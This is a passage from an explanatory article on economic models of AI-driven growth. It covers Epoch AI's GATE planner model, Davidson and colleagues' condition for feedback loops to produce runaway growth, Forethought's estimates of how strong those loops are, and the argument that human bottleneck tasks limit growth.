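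Adjustment costs slow the planner down much sooner. The "new hardware" in the equation is what remains after paying a premium for speed. If x is the capacity added in a year as a fraction of existing capacity, each unit costs this multiple of its basic price:

[(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] / (χ·a·x)

The default for a is 2 years, because chip factories have typically taken 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The exponent χ (chi) is 4 by default, and users can set it between 3 and 5. The table gives the multiples that the formula implies.

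| New capacity as a share of existing capacity | Net growth after depreciation | χ = 3 | χ = 4 | χ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 20% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 70% | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |
| 200% | 170% | 10 | 39 | 156 |

For ordinary capital, adding 100 percent in a year costs only 1.5 times the basic price. There is little evidence for the much steeper curve. Epoch AI knows how long factories take to build, but it chose the exponent of 4 by judging that chip supply must be harder to expand than other capital. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper, called the adjustment-cost assumptions controversial. Oddly, the premium rises even when the extra capacity comes from better chips rather than more factories, because the formula measures capacity in FLOP.

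### From compute to automated tasks

The planner splits effective compute between training and running AI systems. The compute needed for training doesn't depend on how much the model is used, since anyone can copy a trained model, but running it takes compute for every hour of work. For simplicity, GATE has one training run that never ends, and the planner chooses how much compute to add to it each year.

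The size of this run determines how many tasks AI can do. AI starts with 10 percent of tasks, a figure that Epoch AI inferred partly from compute's share of world output. That share of tasks stays fixed until training passes a threshold. Every tenfold increase in training after that automates roughly another 15 percent of tasks, until AI can do all of them, physical as well as cognitive, at 10^36.5 effective FLOP. Going from the threshold to full automation takes about 6 orders of magnitude more training, compared with 4 in Davidson's best guess.

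Using more compute to run a model can replace some of its training. By default, 100 times as much running compute is worth 10 times as much training. The limit is 100,000 times as much running compute, which is worth about 316 times as much training, so a training run of 10^34 effective FLOP is enough for full automation. The next table shows the path under the default settings.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Training needed (effective FLOP) | Multiple of the largest run at the start | Lowest running cost of one digital worker on the hardest of these tasks (effective FLOP a year) |
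|---|---|---|---|
| just over 10% | 10^28 | 230 | 10^16 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^30 | 100,000 | 3 × 10^19 |
| 90% | 2 × 10^33 | 44 million | 10^23 |
| 100% | 10^34 | 200 million | 10^24 |

A digital worker is the amount of compute for running AI that matches one person at a task. On the least demanding tasks, a digital worker needs about 10^15 FLOP a year, an estimate based loosely on early software for recognising printed characters. On the most demanding, it needs about 30 times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation done by a human brain. GATE starts in 2025 with 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI, enough for only 10,000 digital workers on the most demanding tasks, even if somebody had already trained a suitable AI model.

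Those figures are the minimum compute requirements. A task that AI can only just manage, by thinking for as long as possible, takes 100,000 times as much compute. At that rate, the first digital worker on the hardest task would need ten times all the compute available for running AI at the start. More training reduces the compute needed, so the planner keeps training larger models even after AI can technically do a task.

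Golub wanted the paper to explain more clearly how a model's running costs depend on its size. In GATE's formula, a larger model never costs more to run than a smaller one. Epoch AI recognises that using a very capable model for a simple task might waste compute, but ignores this because it expects the effect to be small.

### From automated tasks to output

People and digital workers can both do automated tasks, and only people can do the rest. Adding up all the tasks gives effective labour, which combines with ordinary capital to produce output:

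output = A · (effective labour)^0.65 · (ordinary capital)^0.35

A is general productivity, which stays constant. Users can add a fixed input such as land, though the default leaves it out.

GATE combines tasks with the same kind of formula as Davidson's model, but sets ρ to −0.65 instead of −0.5, which gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. By default, displaced workers move to other tasks immediately, while in the alternative setting they never work again. Neither is realistic, but comparing them shows how much labour mobility could matter.

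The table shows the largest possible output if AI supplied unlimited labour on the automated tasks and the stock of ordinary capital did not change. It expresses output as a multiple of what people could produce without AI.

| ρ (elasticity) | 50% automated, workers move | 50% automated, workers leave | 90% automated, workers move | 90% automated, workers leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (0.83) | 15 | 9.5 | 7,900 | 1,800 |
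| −0.65 (0.61) | 3.1 | 2 | 45 | 10 |
| −5 (0.17) | 1.7 | 1.1 | 6 | 1.3 |

Substitutability therefore greatly affects output while automation is partial. At ρ = −5, the most pessimistic value users can choose, automating nine-tenths of the world's work might raise output by only a third. But once AI can do everything, the ceiling disappears for every value of ρ. This is probably why Epoch AI finds that labour mobility only modestly affects the overall path of growth.

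After full automation, the planner can buy both inputs to production, and the economy approaches the middle case of the one-equation model, where α equals 1. Better chips and algorithms speed up growth on the way there, but both can improve only up to a limit.

Like Davidson's model, GATE leaves out research that raises general productivity. Epoch AI explains that including it would often produce hyperbolic growth and infinite consumption, which the planner's calculation cannot easily handle. Growth in GATE can speed up for many years and then level off, but the levelling off results from how Epoch AI built the model and isn't evidence against runaway growth.

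### How the planner decides

Every year the planner divides output into five parts: consumption, compute hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner chooses the whole sequence of divisions at once to maximise the sum over time of:

e^(−(β − n)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person and n is population growth, which is 0.25 percent a year. The discount rate β is 5 percent, so the planner gives consumption next year about 5 percent less weight than consumption today. (This β is unrelated to the β that measures diminishing returns to research.) The parameter η (eta), with a default of 1.45, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A computer finds the plan, which covers about 160 years in one-year steps, by repeatedly adjusting a trial version.

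The planner knows from the beginning that enough compute will eventually automate every task, which makes early investment extremely attractive. Suppose full automation would multiply everyone's consumption by ten, and that it will arrive in 20 years. How much would the planner give up today to have it one year sooner? With the default settings of the formula, the answer is 39 percent of this year's consumption. (This is an illustration with a single jump in consumption, not an output of the full model.)

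The share the planner would give up depends heavily on η. If η is 1, the planner would give up 59 percent. If it is 6, the highest value in Epoch AI's range, the planner would give up only 6 percent, because extra consumption is worth little to people who are already going to be rich. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent lowers the share from about 50 to 29 percent. If consumption rose a hundredfold instead of tenfold, the share would rise only to about 48 percent.

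Adjustment costs are another reason for the planner to start early. With χ at 4, each unit of new capacity costs about ten times the basic price if the hardware stock doubles every year, and about five times if it doubles every two years. A planner who knows the world will need much more compute therefore spreads the purchases over as many years as possible.

In GATE, the planner takes the first wave of AI spending from consumption and from investment in ordinary capital, before AI has added much to output, so this spending is mostly not a reinvestment of AI output. Later, as automation raises output, the larger economy can pay for more compute, and more of the spending comes from output that AI has added.

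Ryan Greenblatt, in *Comments from Ryan*, thought GATE modelled this later stage better than earlier work, including Davidson's model. He singled out the process of making money from AI automation and investing it in chip factories. He spent about three hours on his review and skimmed parts of the paper, so this is an informed first impression. GATE connects output to the cost of new hardware more carefully than a timetable could. But it has no revenue, because the planner allocates goods directly and nobody sells anything.

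### Ten percent of world output for compute

In announcing *GATE*, Epoch AI reported that investment in compute may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. This investment comes before most of the economic gains, which arrive over about a decade. Economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent, or roughly 6 to 60 percent a year, and it speeds up as AI takes over more tasks.

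Only the upper part of that range is explosive growth by the 30 percent definition, but all of it fits the definition based on a rising growth rate, at least until automation is complete.

Epoch AI said that, even with cautious assumptions about research, the world could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. It did not name a year for full automation. A rough calculation from the default settings shows that the largest training run has to grow by 8.3 orders of magnitude to automate everything.

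| Source of growth over ten years | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Moving half of the compute used for running AI into training | 2.0 |
| Spending 10% of 2025 world output on hardware every year | 2.5 |
| Better chips and algorithms, at their starting rates | 3.5 |
| Total | 8.0 |

That would be enough to automate about 95 percent of tasks after ten years. The calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of research, which would slow progress, and the planner's larger research budgets, which would speed it up. But it suggests that two decades is an unsurprising answer if the world spends a tenth of its output on compute. Without the extra hardware or the shift to training, progress in chips and algorithms at their starting rates would take about 24 years to supply the 8.3 orders of magnitude.

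The least believable result is the amount of spending. By default, the planner invests 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion, in AI in the first year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and attributes such predictions to the model's limitations, including the assumption that software alone can replace people in every task. It also warns that investment near the start of a simulation may be very different from actual investment, because the planner chooses the best plan from scratch.

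GATE's treatment of adjustment costs probably contributes to the jump. The cost depends on how fast the stock of compute grows, and the planner can change spending overnight by paying a huge premium. With the default starting values, spending $200 billion on hardware in the first year adds about 1.3 times the existing capacity. Spending 50 times as much adds 4.2 times the existing capacity, which is only about three times as much new hardware. Real investors facing that price would probably wait. They would also have to find workers, building sites and electricity first, which GATE represents only through the adjustment-cost curve.

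Epoch AI recommends GATE for its broad qualitative patterns and says the numbers are much less reliable. It presents the numbers as consequences of the chosen assumptions, not as its own forecasts. The computer may also settle on a plan that is not the best one, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot.

### Which settings matter most

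In Epoch AI's experience, the most important settings are the training requirement, the range of training over which automation happens, and the returns to hardware and software research. Epoch planned to publish a sensitivity analysis and a follow-up paper on the model's predictions, but the March 2025 release included neither. The direction of most effects is clear from the equations, which can also be used to estimate the rough size of some.

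The training requirement could be anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 effective FLOP. The largest training run has to grow by 4.8 orders of magnitude before AI can do everything if the requirement is at the lower end, and by 12.8 if it is at the upper end. Under the ceilings, better chips and algorithms can supply at most 9 of those 12.8 orders of magnitude, so more hardware would have to supply at least 3.8.

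Automation begins earlier if it happens over a wider range of training while the requirement for full automation stays the same. With the narrowest range that Epoch AI considers plausible, training has to grow about 10,000-fold before AI can do any new tasks, while with the widest, AI can do new tasks immediately.

Changing the adjustment-cost exponent from 3 to 5 has a large effect at first. If the planner spends 10 percent of world output on hardware in the first year, the higher exponent cuts the added capacity from 8.9 to 2.7 times the existing stock. But after ten years of such spending, the two cases differ by about 0.65 orders of magnitude, which is as much progress as chips and algorithms make in two years at their starting rates. This may explain why Epoch AI's list of the most important settings doesn't include adjustment costs, even though they look severe in the formula.

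Epoch AI also built two optional additions that make investment more cautious. One covers research externalities, the benefits of research that go to people other than those who paid for it. A firm that discovers a better algorithm might capture only a small part of its value, so it would spend less on research than the planner. With this option on, the planner acts by default as if each dollar of research were only an eighth of a dollar, and never corrects that assumption. This reduces research and slows automation. The effect might be fairly mild with λ at 0.14, since dividing the budget by eight reduces the resulting growth in efficiency by only a quarter.

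The other addition makes investors unsure whether AI can automate every task. In Epoch AI's example, investors start with a 50 percent chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that it stops at 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it reaches all of them. Once AI passes the halfway mark, they rule out the first possibility. The updating rule in *GATE* then gives a 60 percent chance of stopping at 80 percent and a 40 percent chance of full automation. The documentation instead gives 55 and 45 percent, because it splits the discarded 50 percent evenly. Investors spend less while they have these doubts, so automation and growth arrive later.

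This is more reasonable than assuming investors are certain, but the highest level of automation they consider possible always turns out to be the true one. GATE can therefore represent investors who were too cautious, but not a boom in which they spend trillions on a technology that then stalls. That is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know whether such large investments are wise.

### What else Epoch AI left out

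Epoch AI lists many limitations of GATE, which bias its growth predictions in different directions. The model leaves out technological progress outside AI, which makes growth too slow. It also lets software do physical jobs without robots and ignores the possibility that developers run out of training data, both of which make growth too fast. GATE also omits regulations that reserve some jobs for people, and new tasks that might appear as old ones disappear. Many economists consider such new tasks an important reason why earlier automation did not cause lasting mass unemployment.

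Measuring all AI progress as effective compute also obscures a limit on the size of training runs. Some training steps have to happen one after another, so more chips cannot always make a run larger. *GATE* cites estimates that this could severely limit training beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Even if algorithms reached their default ceiling, a run of 10^34 effective FLOP would need 10^30 physical FLOP, which is inside that range. The planner might then have plenty of money and chips but be unable to train the model that would complete automation.

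The model is also unreliable near and after full automation. Training is valuable in GATE mainly because it lets AI do more human tasks, so the planner stops training once AI can do them all. In reality, training AI to do things no person can might still be very profitable.

### A planner in place of competing firms

Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures", especially in the markets for developing and using AI. This is a sensible starting point, because nobody knows how many leading AI companies there will be in ten years or how much of the value they create they will be able to keep. Epoch AI thinks the planner's choices may approximate what would happen if the main markets were competitive, apart from research externalities.

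It also lists the omission of firms among the model's significant limitations. A company with little competition might hold back a new system to protect an existing product, or release one early to keep a rival out of the market. GATE models neither decision. Real companies could invest less than the planner because customers and competitors get much of the benefit. They could also invest more if several of them each pay to train nearly the same model in the hope of finishing first, whereas the planner trains one model for everybody.

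GATE cannot show who gains from AI, which is a more basic problem than an inaccurate investment rate. It has one stock of compute, one largest training run and one representative household, whose consumption is the world average. In the model, a path on which every country gets ten times richer is the same as one on which a single company's shareholders get almost everything, provided the totals match. GATE also has no wages or profits, so it cannot show what happens to people who live from their work or to the owners of the chips.

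The missing prices also make the model harder to test. Interest rates and share prices depend on what investors expect, so a version of GATE with markets could produce predictions to check against actual rates and prices years before automation was complete. Epoch AI lists such a version first among its suggestions for future work. Golub doubted particular assumptions but thought that writing down explicit equations was valuable because it gives economists "a starting point to argue about".

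## How strong the feedback loops must be for growth to run away

In 2026, Davidson and colleagues derived a rule for when growth runs away, which neither GATE nor Davidson's 2023 simulation includes. For each part of the economy in which AI can work, they divide AI's share of the tasks by a number that measures how hard further progress is. Growth runs away if these ratios add up to more than 1. They build up to this sum through simpler models.

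### Research alone

The simplest case has one research field, AI software, and no money. Semi-endogenous growth models describe its progress with this equation:

dS/dt = k · R^λ · S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β again measures diminishing returns. Dividing by S gives a growth rate of k·R^λ/S^β, which falls as S rises if R stays fixed.

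Now suppose that AI systems do the research. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R equals compute, C, multiplied by S:

growth rate of S = k · C^λ · S^(λ−β)

With a fixed stock of compute, progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Only the ratio β/λ matters for this threshold, so from here on λ is 1 and β stands for that ratio. If AI can do only a share f of the research tasks, 1 percent more AI researchers add only f percent to research effort, and the condition for runaway growth becomes f/β > 1.

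Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this is an explosion of labour. S measures how efficiently a given AI system runs, so the equation yields more and more researchers of the same ability. Developers could also make the systems smarter, so Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound.

Modellers usually estimate 1/β from historical data, as Davidson did for his r. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional model, in which an explosion follows if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown.

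The timing depends heavily on how far β lies below 1. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues of their work for general readers, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by about two-thirds a year since 2012, so efficiency has roughly tripled each year. The table shows what the equation implies if fully automated research starts at this pace and compute stays fixed.

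| β for software | What happens to software efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | infinite after 4.6 years |
| 0.95 | infinite after 18 years |
| 0.99 | infinite after 91 years |
| 1 | triples every year for ever |
| 1.25 | grows about 200-fold in ten years, ever more slowly |

Nobody can measure β precisely enough to distinguish 0.95 from 1.05. The equation also reaches infinity only if nothing interrupts growth first. In the first row, software passes GATE's default ceiling, a 10,000-fold improvement, about nine months before that point.

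### Two fields that speed each other up

Suppose that software research gains only from better chips and hardware research gains only from better software. A 1 percent improvement in chips eventually improves software by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent improvement in software eventually improves chips by 3 percent. A 1 percent improvement in chips then becomes 1.5 percent after one pass through the loop and 2.25 percent after two. The loop amplifies improvements even though chips have a weak effect on software and neither field's progress directly speeds up its own research.

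With more fields, an improvement spreads by many routes at once. A square table, or matrix, can hold all the links, with a row for each field that benefits and a column for each field that provides the benefit. Each round of feedback multiplies the list of current improvements by this matrix. After many rounds, the improvements usually settle into fixed proportions, and each further round multiplies them all by the same number, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix.

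The largest eigenvalue decides the outcome because any starting set of improvements is a mix of patterns, and the matrix multiplies each pattern by its own factor every round. The largest eigenvalue is the largest of these factors, and its pattern soon dominates the others. If it is above 1, each round is eventually bigger than the last and growth runs away, and if it is below 1, all the patterns die out. In the example, one circuit of the loop takes two steps and multiplies improvements by 1.5, so the eigenvalue is the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22.

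The matrix is simpler when AI does part of the research in both fields, since both then draw on one pool of AI labour. The pool grows by 1 percent whether software or chips improve by 1 percent, so the two columns of the matrix are identical, and the largest eigenvalue is just the sum of the two fields' own strengths:

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H

S stands for software and H for hardware. Suppose β is 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware, and AI does 40 percent of software research and 14 percent of hardware research. If the pool grows by 1 percent, software eventually improves by 0.4 percent and chips by 0.7 percent, which together enlarge the pool by another 1.1 percent. Neither field could sustain the growth alone, because each adds less than the initial 1 percent.

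### Output pays for more AI labour

Buying more compute is a third way to enlarge the pool. If society spends a constant share of output on compute, 1 percent more output eventually means 1 percent more compute, and so 1 percent more AI labour, even if chips and algorithms don't change.

AI raises output by doing tasks in the production of goods and services. It also contributes to general research, which covers technology other than chips and AI software. Let f_Y and f_A be AI's shares of the tasks in production and general research. The elasticity of output is α with respect to ordinary capital and 1 − α with respect to labour, where 1 − α is about 0.6 today.

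A 1 percent increase in AI labour raises the total labour of people and machines in production by f_Y percent. Output rises by less at first, because the stock of ordinary capital, such as buildings and tools, has not yet grown. The extra output also pays for more of this capital, and once it has caught up, output has risen by the full f_Y percent. The same increase in AI labour improves general technology by f_A/β_A percent. A 1 percent improvement in general technology raises output by 1 percent directly, and by a total of 1/(1 − α) percent, or about 1.7 percent, once capital has caught up.

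Adding everything that 1 percent more AI labour does to the future supply of AI labour gives the condition that Davidson and colleagues derive:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

The first and last terms represent the economic feedback loop, and the middle two represent the technological one. The condition is that each 1 percent increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of more than 1 percent. In their summary for general readers, Davidson and colleagues describe this as every dollar spent on running AI ultimately returning more than a dollar of output, which is easy to misread because any profitable investment returns more than a dollar.

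The result agrees with earlier models. Jones gave ChatGPT a model with one kind of technology and one kind of capital. In ChatGPT's proof, the effect of ideas on capital times the effect of capital on ideas is a "loop gain" that must exceed 1. Without the software and hardware terms, the sum above can be rearranged into exactly this product. The sum also reproduces Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold. The paper's value for β_A is 3.1, and 1/3.1 is their estimate of 0.32. If AI does all general research, f_Y has to exceed 46 percent, which puts the total exponent on capital, including AI labour, at their threshold of 0.68. This agreement helps check the algebra, but it isn't independent evidence about the world, because both results rest on the same growth theory and on Bloom and colleagues' estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find.

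### Thirteen percent of tasks

In the paper, β_S is about 1, β_H about 0.2 and β_A about 3.1. Automating a given share of tasks therefore has a weight of 1 in production, 1 in software research, 5 in hardware research and about 0.5 in general research. These weights add up to about 7.5, so growth runs away once AI does a little over 1/7.5, or 13 percent, of the tasks in every sector.

| Where AI does the tasks | Share at which the sum reaches 1 |
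|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research only | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100% |
| Production of goods and services only | 100% |
| General research only | never (the sum is 0.54 at 100%) |

Automating hardware research has the largest effect because chips have improved much faster than the research effort behind them has grown. Davidson and colleagues say that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in final production. The values above give a ratio of five for that comparison, and close to ten only when hardware research is compared with general research.

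The low threshold therefore depends on returns to chip research staying as high as they have been. If β_H rose to 1, the same as for software, the threshold for equal automation would rise from 13 to 28 percent. If chips stopped improving altogether, as physical limits will eventually make them do, it would be 39 percent. By contrast, changing labour's share of income from 0.6 to 0.5 moves the threshold by only a fraction of a percentage point.

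The 13 percent figure also depends on how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues use the Cobb-Douglas form, so a million times as much AI labour on 13 percent of tasks multiplies total labour by about six, and adding more AI labour raises the total without limit. In the stripped-down version of Davidson's 2023 model, automating 13 percent of tasks could never multiply output by more than about 1.5. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but they also show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them.

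Growth would increase substantially before AI reached the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8 percent of tasks is enough to double the long-run growth rate. In a simplified version of their model with slow human population growth, the long-run growth rate is proportional to (1 − f)/(1 − 7.54f), where f is the share of tasks that AI does in every sector. The rate therefore rises more and more steeply as f approaches the threshold.

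| Share of tasks AI does everywhere | Long-run growth rate compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 times |
| 8% | 2.3 times |
| 10% | 3.7 times |
| 12% | 9.2 times |

With 12 percent automation, an economy that now grows at 3 percent a year would eventually grow at nearly 28 percent. That is almost explosive by the 30 percent definition, even though growth does not run away. Reaching that rate might take a very long time, because feedback this close to the threshold fades slowly and so also builds up slowly.

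Whether AI has reached such thresholds is an empirical question. Cunningham and colleagues, who use a related condition for AI research, tentatively estimate that the feedback is still too weak.

### Reinvestment alone only reaches the boundary

If AI does every task in production and none in research, the sum is exactly 1. As long as technology doesn't improve, this is the steady case of the one-equation model, where reinvesting more raises the growth rate but never makes it keep rising. With 99 percent of production automated, the sum is 0.99, and growth from reinvestment alone eventually fades.

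Automating research has to supply the rest, but it may not need to supply much. If AI does 90 percent of production, the missing 0.1 could come from automating 2 percent of hardware research, 10 percent of software research or about 19 percent of general research. It would be strange for an economy to automate nearly all of its production but almost none of its chip research, so growth in the boundary case would probably run away in practice.

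Growth runs away even if people do all the research, provided they keep improving the machines at a steady rate. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that build robots and double their numbers in the first year, then triple them in the second, because each generation is better at building than the last. If the stock of machines starts out growing at 20 percent a year and machines become 2 percent more productive each year, the growth rate reaches 40 percent after 35 years and about 80 percent after 70.

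Growth can run away without ever becoming infinite, as when output is a double exponential of time (an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially). Ord argues that recent models of AI progress have neglected such growth because they make the speed of progress a power of the current level. In those equations, every path that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. But if speed is proportional to A·log(A), where A is the current level, A grows faster than any exponential and still remains finite at every date. Ord's test is to add up the time needed for each small step upwards. If the total is finite, there is a singularity, meaning a date at which the curve becomes vertical.

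Software research has a similar boundary case at β_S = 1, where full automation gives software a constant growth rate only while the stock of compute is constant. The growth rate is k·C, so it doubles whenever compute doubles. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. Fully automated software research would keep speeding up as long as investors kept paying for that expansion, whether or not AI had earned the money.

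### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

In the condition, software research contributes 1, hardware research 0.25, production 0.05 and general research about 0.03. These sum to 1.33, well above the threshold of 1. Software research alone would only reach the threshold, so the acceleration depends on the other 0.33, three-quarters of which comes from the 5 percent of chip research that AI does. If chips stopped improving, the sum would still be 1.08, but the singularity would probably come much later because the excess would be so small.

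The simulation leaves out bottlenecks between tasks, and the paper presents it as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration. It adds that output can take many decades to reach infinity when the feedback is only just strong enough. The six-year result therefore depends on a fast start and feedback well above the threshold, because meeting the threshold doesn't by itself determine the timing.

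A more basic difficulty, which Ord raises, is that each trip round the loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. If every trip takes six months, there are twenty trips in ten years, and the result is finite however large the improvement from each one. A singularity requires the trips to get shorter quickly. If the first takes a year and each later trip takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, and even a fixed gain per trip is enough for a singularity.

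Differential equations such as those in the 2026 paper have no minimum generation time. That might be a tolerable approximation for software for a while, but it is much less plausible for the loops that go through chips and output, because chip factories take about two years to build. Since those loops supply the whole margin above 1 in the simulation, the six-year date looks too early even if the estimates of β are right. Growth could still speed up for years before the shortest possible generation time began to hold it back. Ord also allows for this, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity.

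### Why the savings rate is missing

Although the loop runs on reinvested output, the condition doesn't include the savings rate because it compares percentage changes. If one economy spends 10 percent of its output on compute and another spends 20 percent, 1 percent more output means 1 percent more spending on compute in both. The second economy has more compute at every date, but its loop is no stronger.

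The proof that Jones obtained from ChatGPT leads to the same conclusion. The share of output that people save appears in a constant that multiplies the speed of growth, but not in the exponent that determines whether growth reaches infinity in finite time.

In the one-equation model, an economy that saved too little could stay below a threshold and shrink, because the only stock that could grow was capital, which wears out. Jones's model also has ideas, which do not wear out. As long as there is some capital, ideas keep accumulating and eventually make capital productive enough to outgrow depreciation. Low saving therefore delays runaway growth, perhaps by many years, but does not prevent it.

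All of this assumes a constant savings rate. A rising rate adds to growth while it rises, which is how compute can double every seven months in a world economy that grows about 3 percent a year. But the rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the extra growth is temporary. A falling rate is a bigger threat to the result. People who expect to be very rich might see little reason to save, and if saving fell towards zero fast enough, the loop would lose its funding.

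Trammell and Korinek show that under ordinary assumptions it would not fall fast enough. They consider an economy in which machines can replace people and keep getting better, so the return on capital keeps rising. An investor who chooses between spending now and spending later wants consumption to grow each year at this rate:

(return on capital − discount rate) / η

As in GATE, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The table uses GATE's discount rate of 5 percent.

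| Return on capital | Desired growth in consumption, η = 1.45 | Desired growth in consumption, η = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 24% | 5.8% |
| 100% | 66% | 16% |

A larger η lowers the desired growth rate at any given return, but for any fixed η that rate rises without limit as the return does. Consumption growth can keep accelerating only if output growth does too, so people have to keep investing enough to sustain that acceleration. If everyone else cut their saving until growth levelled off, an individual investor would face a rising return and would gain by saving more.

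The exception is if η rises quickly enough as people get richer. People would then be so nearly satisfied that no return could persuade them to postpone much consumption. We can't rule this out, because nobody has observed people a thousand times richer than those alive today.

How much an economy saves may also depend on who owns the machines. Trammell and Korinek cite work in which people who live mainly from capital save more of their income than people who live mainly from wages. Automation shifts income towards capital owners, which would raise saving. In other models, most capital belongs to retired people who want to spend soon, so saving could fall.

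The argument also assumes that investors receive the return on what they invest. A government could tax away most of that return or limit the building of data centres, and then investors' return would stop rising even if the technology kept improving. So on economic grounds the condition for runaway growth doesn't depend on the savings rate, but political decisions could make the savings rate matter again.

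### How likely each loop is to sustain acceleration

Applying this condition requires measuring β, and the existing measurements are poor. In 2025, Forethought reviewed the evidence for three loops and assigned them rough probabilities. It assumes that AI has already taken over the work in each loop, and it measures each loop's strength by r, the number of times output doubles when total research effort doubles. For a field of research, r equals 1/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

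| Loop | Forethought's view of r | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves AI software | about 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% |
| AI designs better chips | comfortably above 1 | about 65% |
| AI and robots build more chips | robustly above 1 | about 80% |

Estimates of r for software are about 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These measure how much less compute the same job needs, and leave out the new things that better software can do. After allowing for that, and for the limited compute available for experiments, the estimate that Forethought cites is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the 2026 condition, full automation of software research would therefore contribute anything in that range instead of exactly 1, so software alone might fall well short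 of the threshold or go far beyond it.

For chip design, Forethought starts with an r of about 5, from Davidson's historical estimate. Researchers' thinking is only part of the effort behind better chips, and if that part is 60 percent, r falls to 3. Better chips also let developers train more capable AI, which might double r to 6. The easiest improvements have already been made, which lowers r to perhaps 4, and physical limits would lower it further. These adjustments are guesses applied to a single historical ratio, so Forethought's 65 percent is suitably modest even though the estimate is far above 1.

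The 2026 condition gives hardware a weight of 5. Counting only the 60 percent that is thinking lowers the weight to 3 and raises the threshold for equal automation from 13 to 18 percent. This probably overcorrects, since rising output would also pay for more of the laboratories and equipment that make up the other 40 percent.

The chip production loop is the most like reinvestment. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories, so r is 1, the boundary case, before anybody improves anything. Any progress in robotics then pushes r above 1, while scarce raw materials push it down. Forethought's 80 percent estimate in effect assumes that innovation will continue to outpace scarcity, as it has in the past.

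The r values of the separate loops add up, like the terms in the 2026 condition, so the loops are more likely to sustain acceleration together than separately. Forethought puts the chance at about 75 percent for software and chip design combined, and about 90 percent for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that software or chip design was strong enough alone would be over 82 percent. The 75 percent figure is lower because the loops share weaknesses. For example, all three would be weaker than expected if more intelligence did little to help research.

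Forethought describes its note as rough and has limited confidence in its methods. The probabilities also don't account for regulation or any other human obstacle, so the actual chance that progress would accelerate is lower than any of them.

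## The case that reinvestment does not produce runaway growth

Forethought's probabilities apply once AI has taken over all the work in a loop. People who doubt that reinvested AI output will lead to runaway growth mostly question whether AI will reach that point. They argue that if a few essential tasks still need people, extra compute soon stops adding much. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this argument.

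### A two-task economy

Consider an economy with two equally important tasks. AI does one of them, and a fixed number of people do the other. The formula is the one from Davidson's 2023 model, with an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds:

Y = [½·a^(−0.5) + ½·h^(−0.5)]^(−2)

The amount of AI work is a, and the amount of human work is h. Both start at 1, so output does too. The owners reinvest in compute, which raises a. The last column of the table gives α for AI work. In a competitive economy, this α is also AI's share of income.

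| AI work | Output | α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.01 |
| unlimited | 4 | 0 |

With an elasticity of 1, α would stay at 0.5 and 100 times as much AI work would yield ten times the output, rather than the 3.3 times shown in the table.

The 2026 condition for runaway growth uses AI's share of tasks, which equals its share of income when the elasticity is 1. When the elasticity is below 1, runaway growth depends on the income share, which falls as AI work becomes abundant. An economy could therefore meet the condition for a while and then stop meeting it because it had bought so much compute.

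Reinvesting a larger share of output raises the level at which capital stops growing, but doesn't keep it growing indefinitely. With the productivity, depreciation and 80 percent reinvestment share from the one-equation model, capital in the two-task economy starts out growing at 20 percent a year and stops at 3.3 times its initial level. Reinvesting all output raises that limit to 4.7 times.

Computing seems to fit this pattern. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Chad Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls tasks like that decision weak links. He thinks faster growth is distinctly possible, but only after AI has automated the vast majority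 of them.

The same formula shows that making one product abundant can add little to total income. If software earned 2 percent of income and the elasticity were a half, unlimited free software would make the economy about 2 percent richer.

### What past automation suggests

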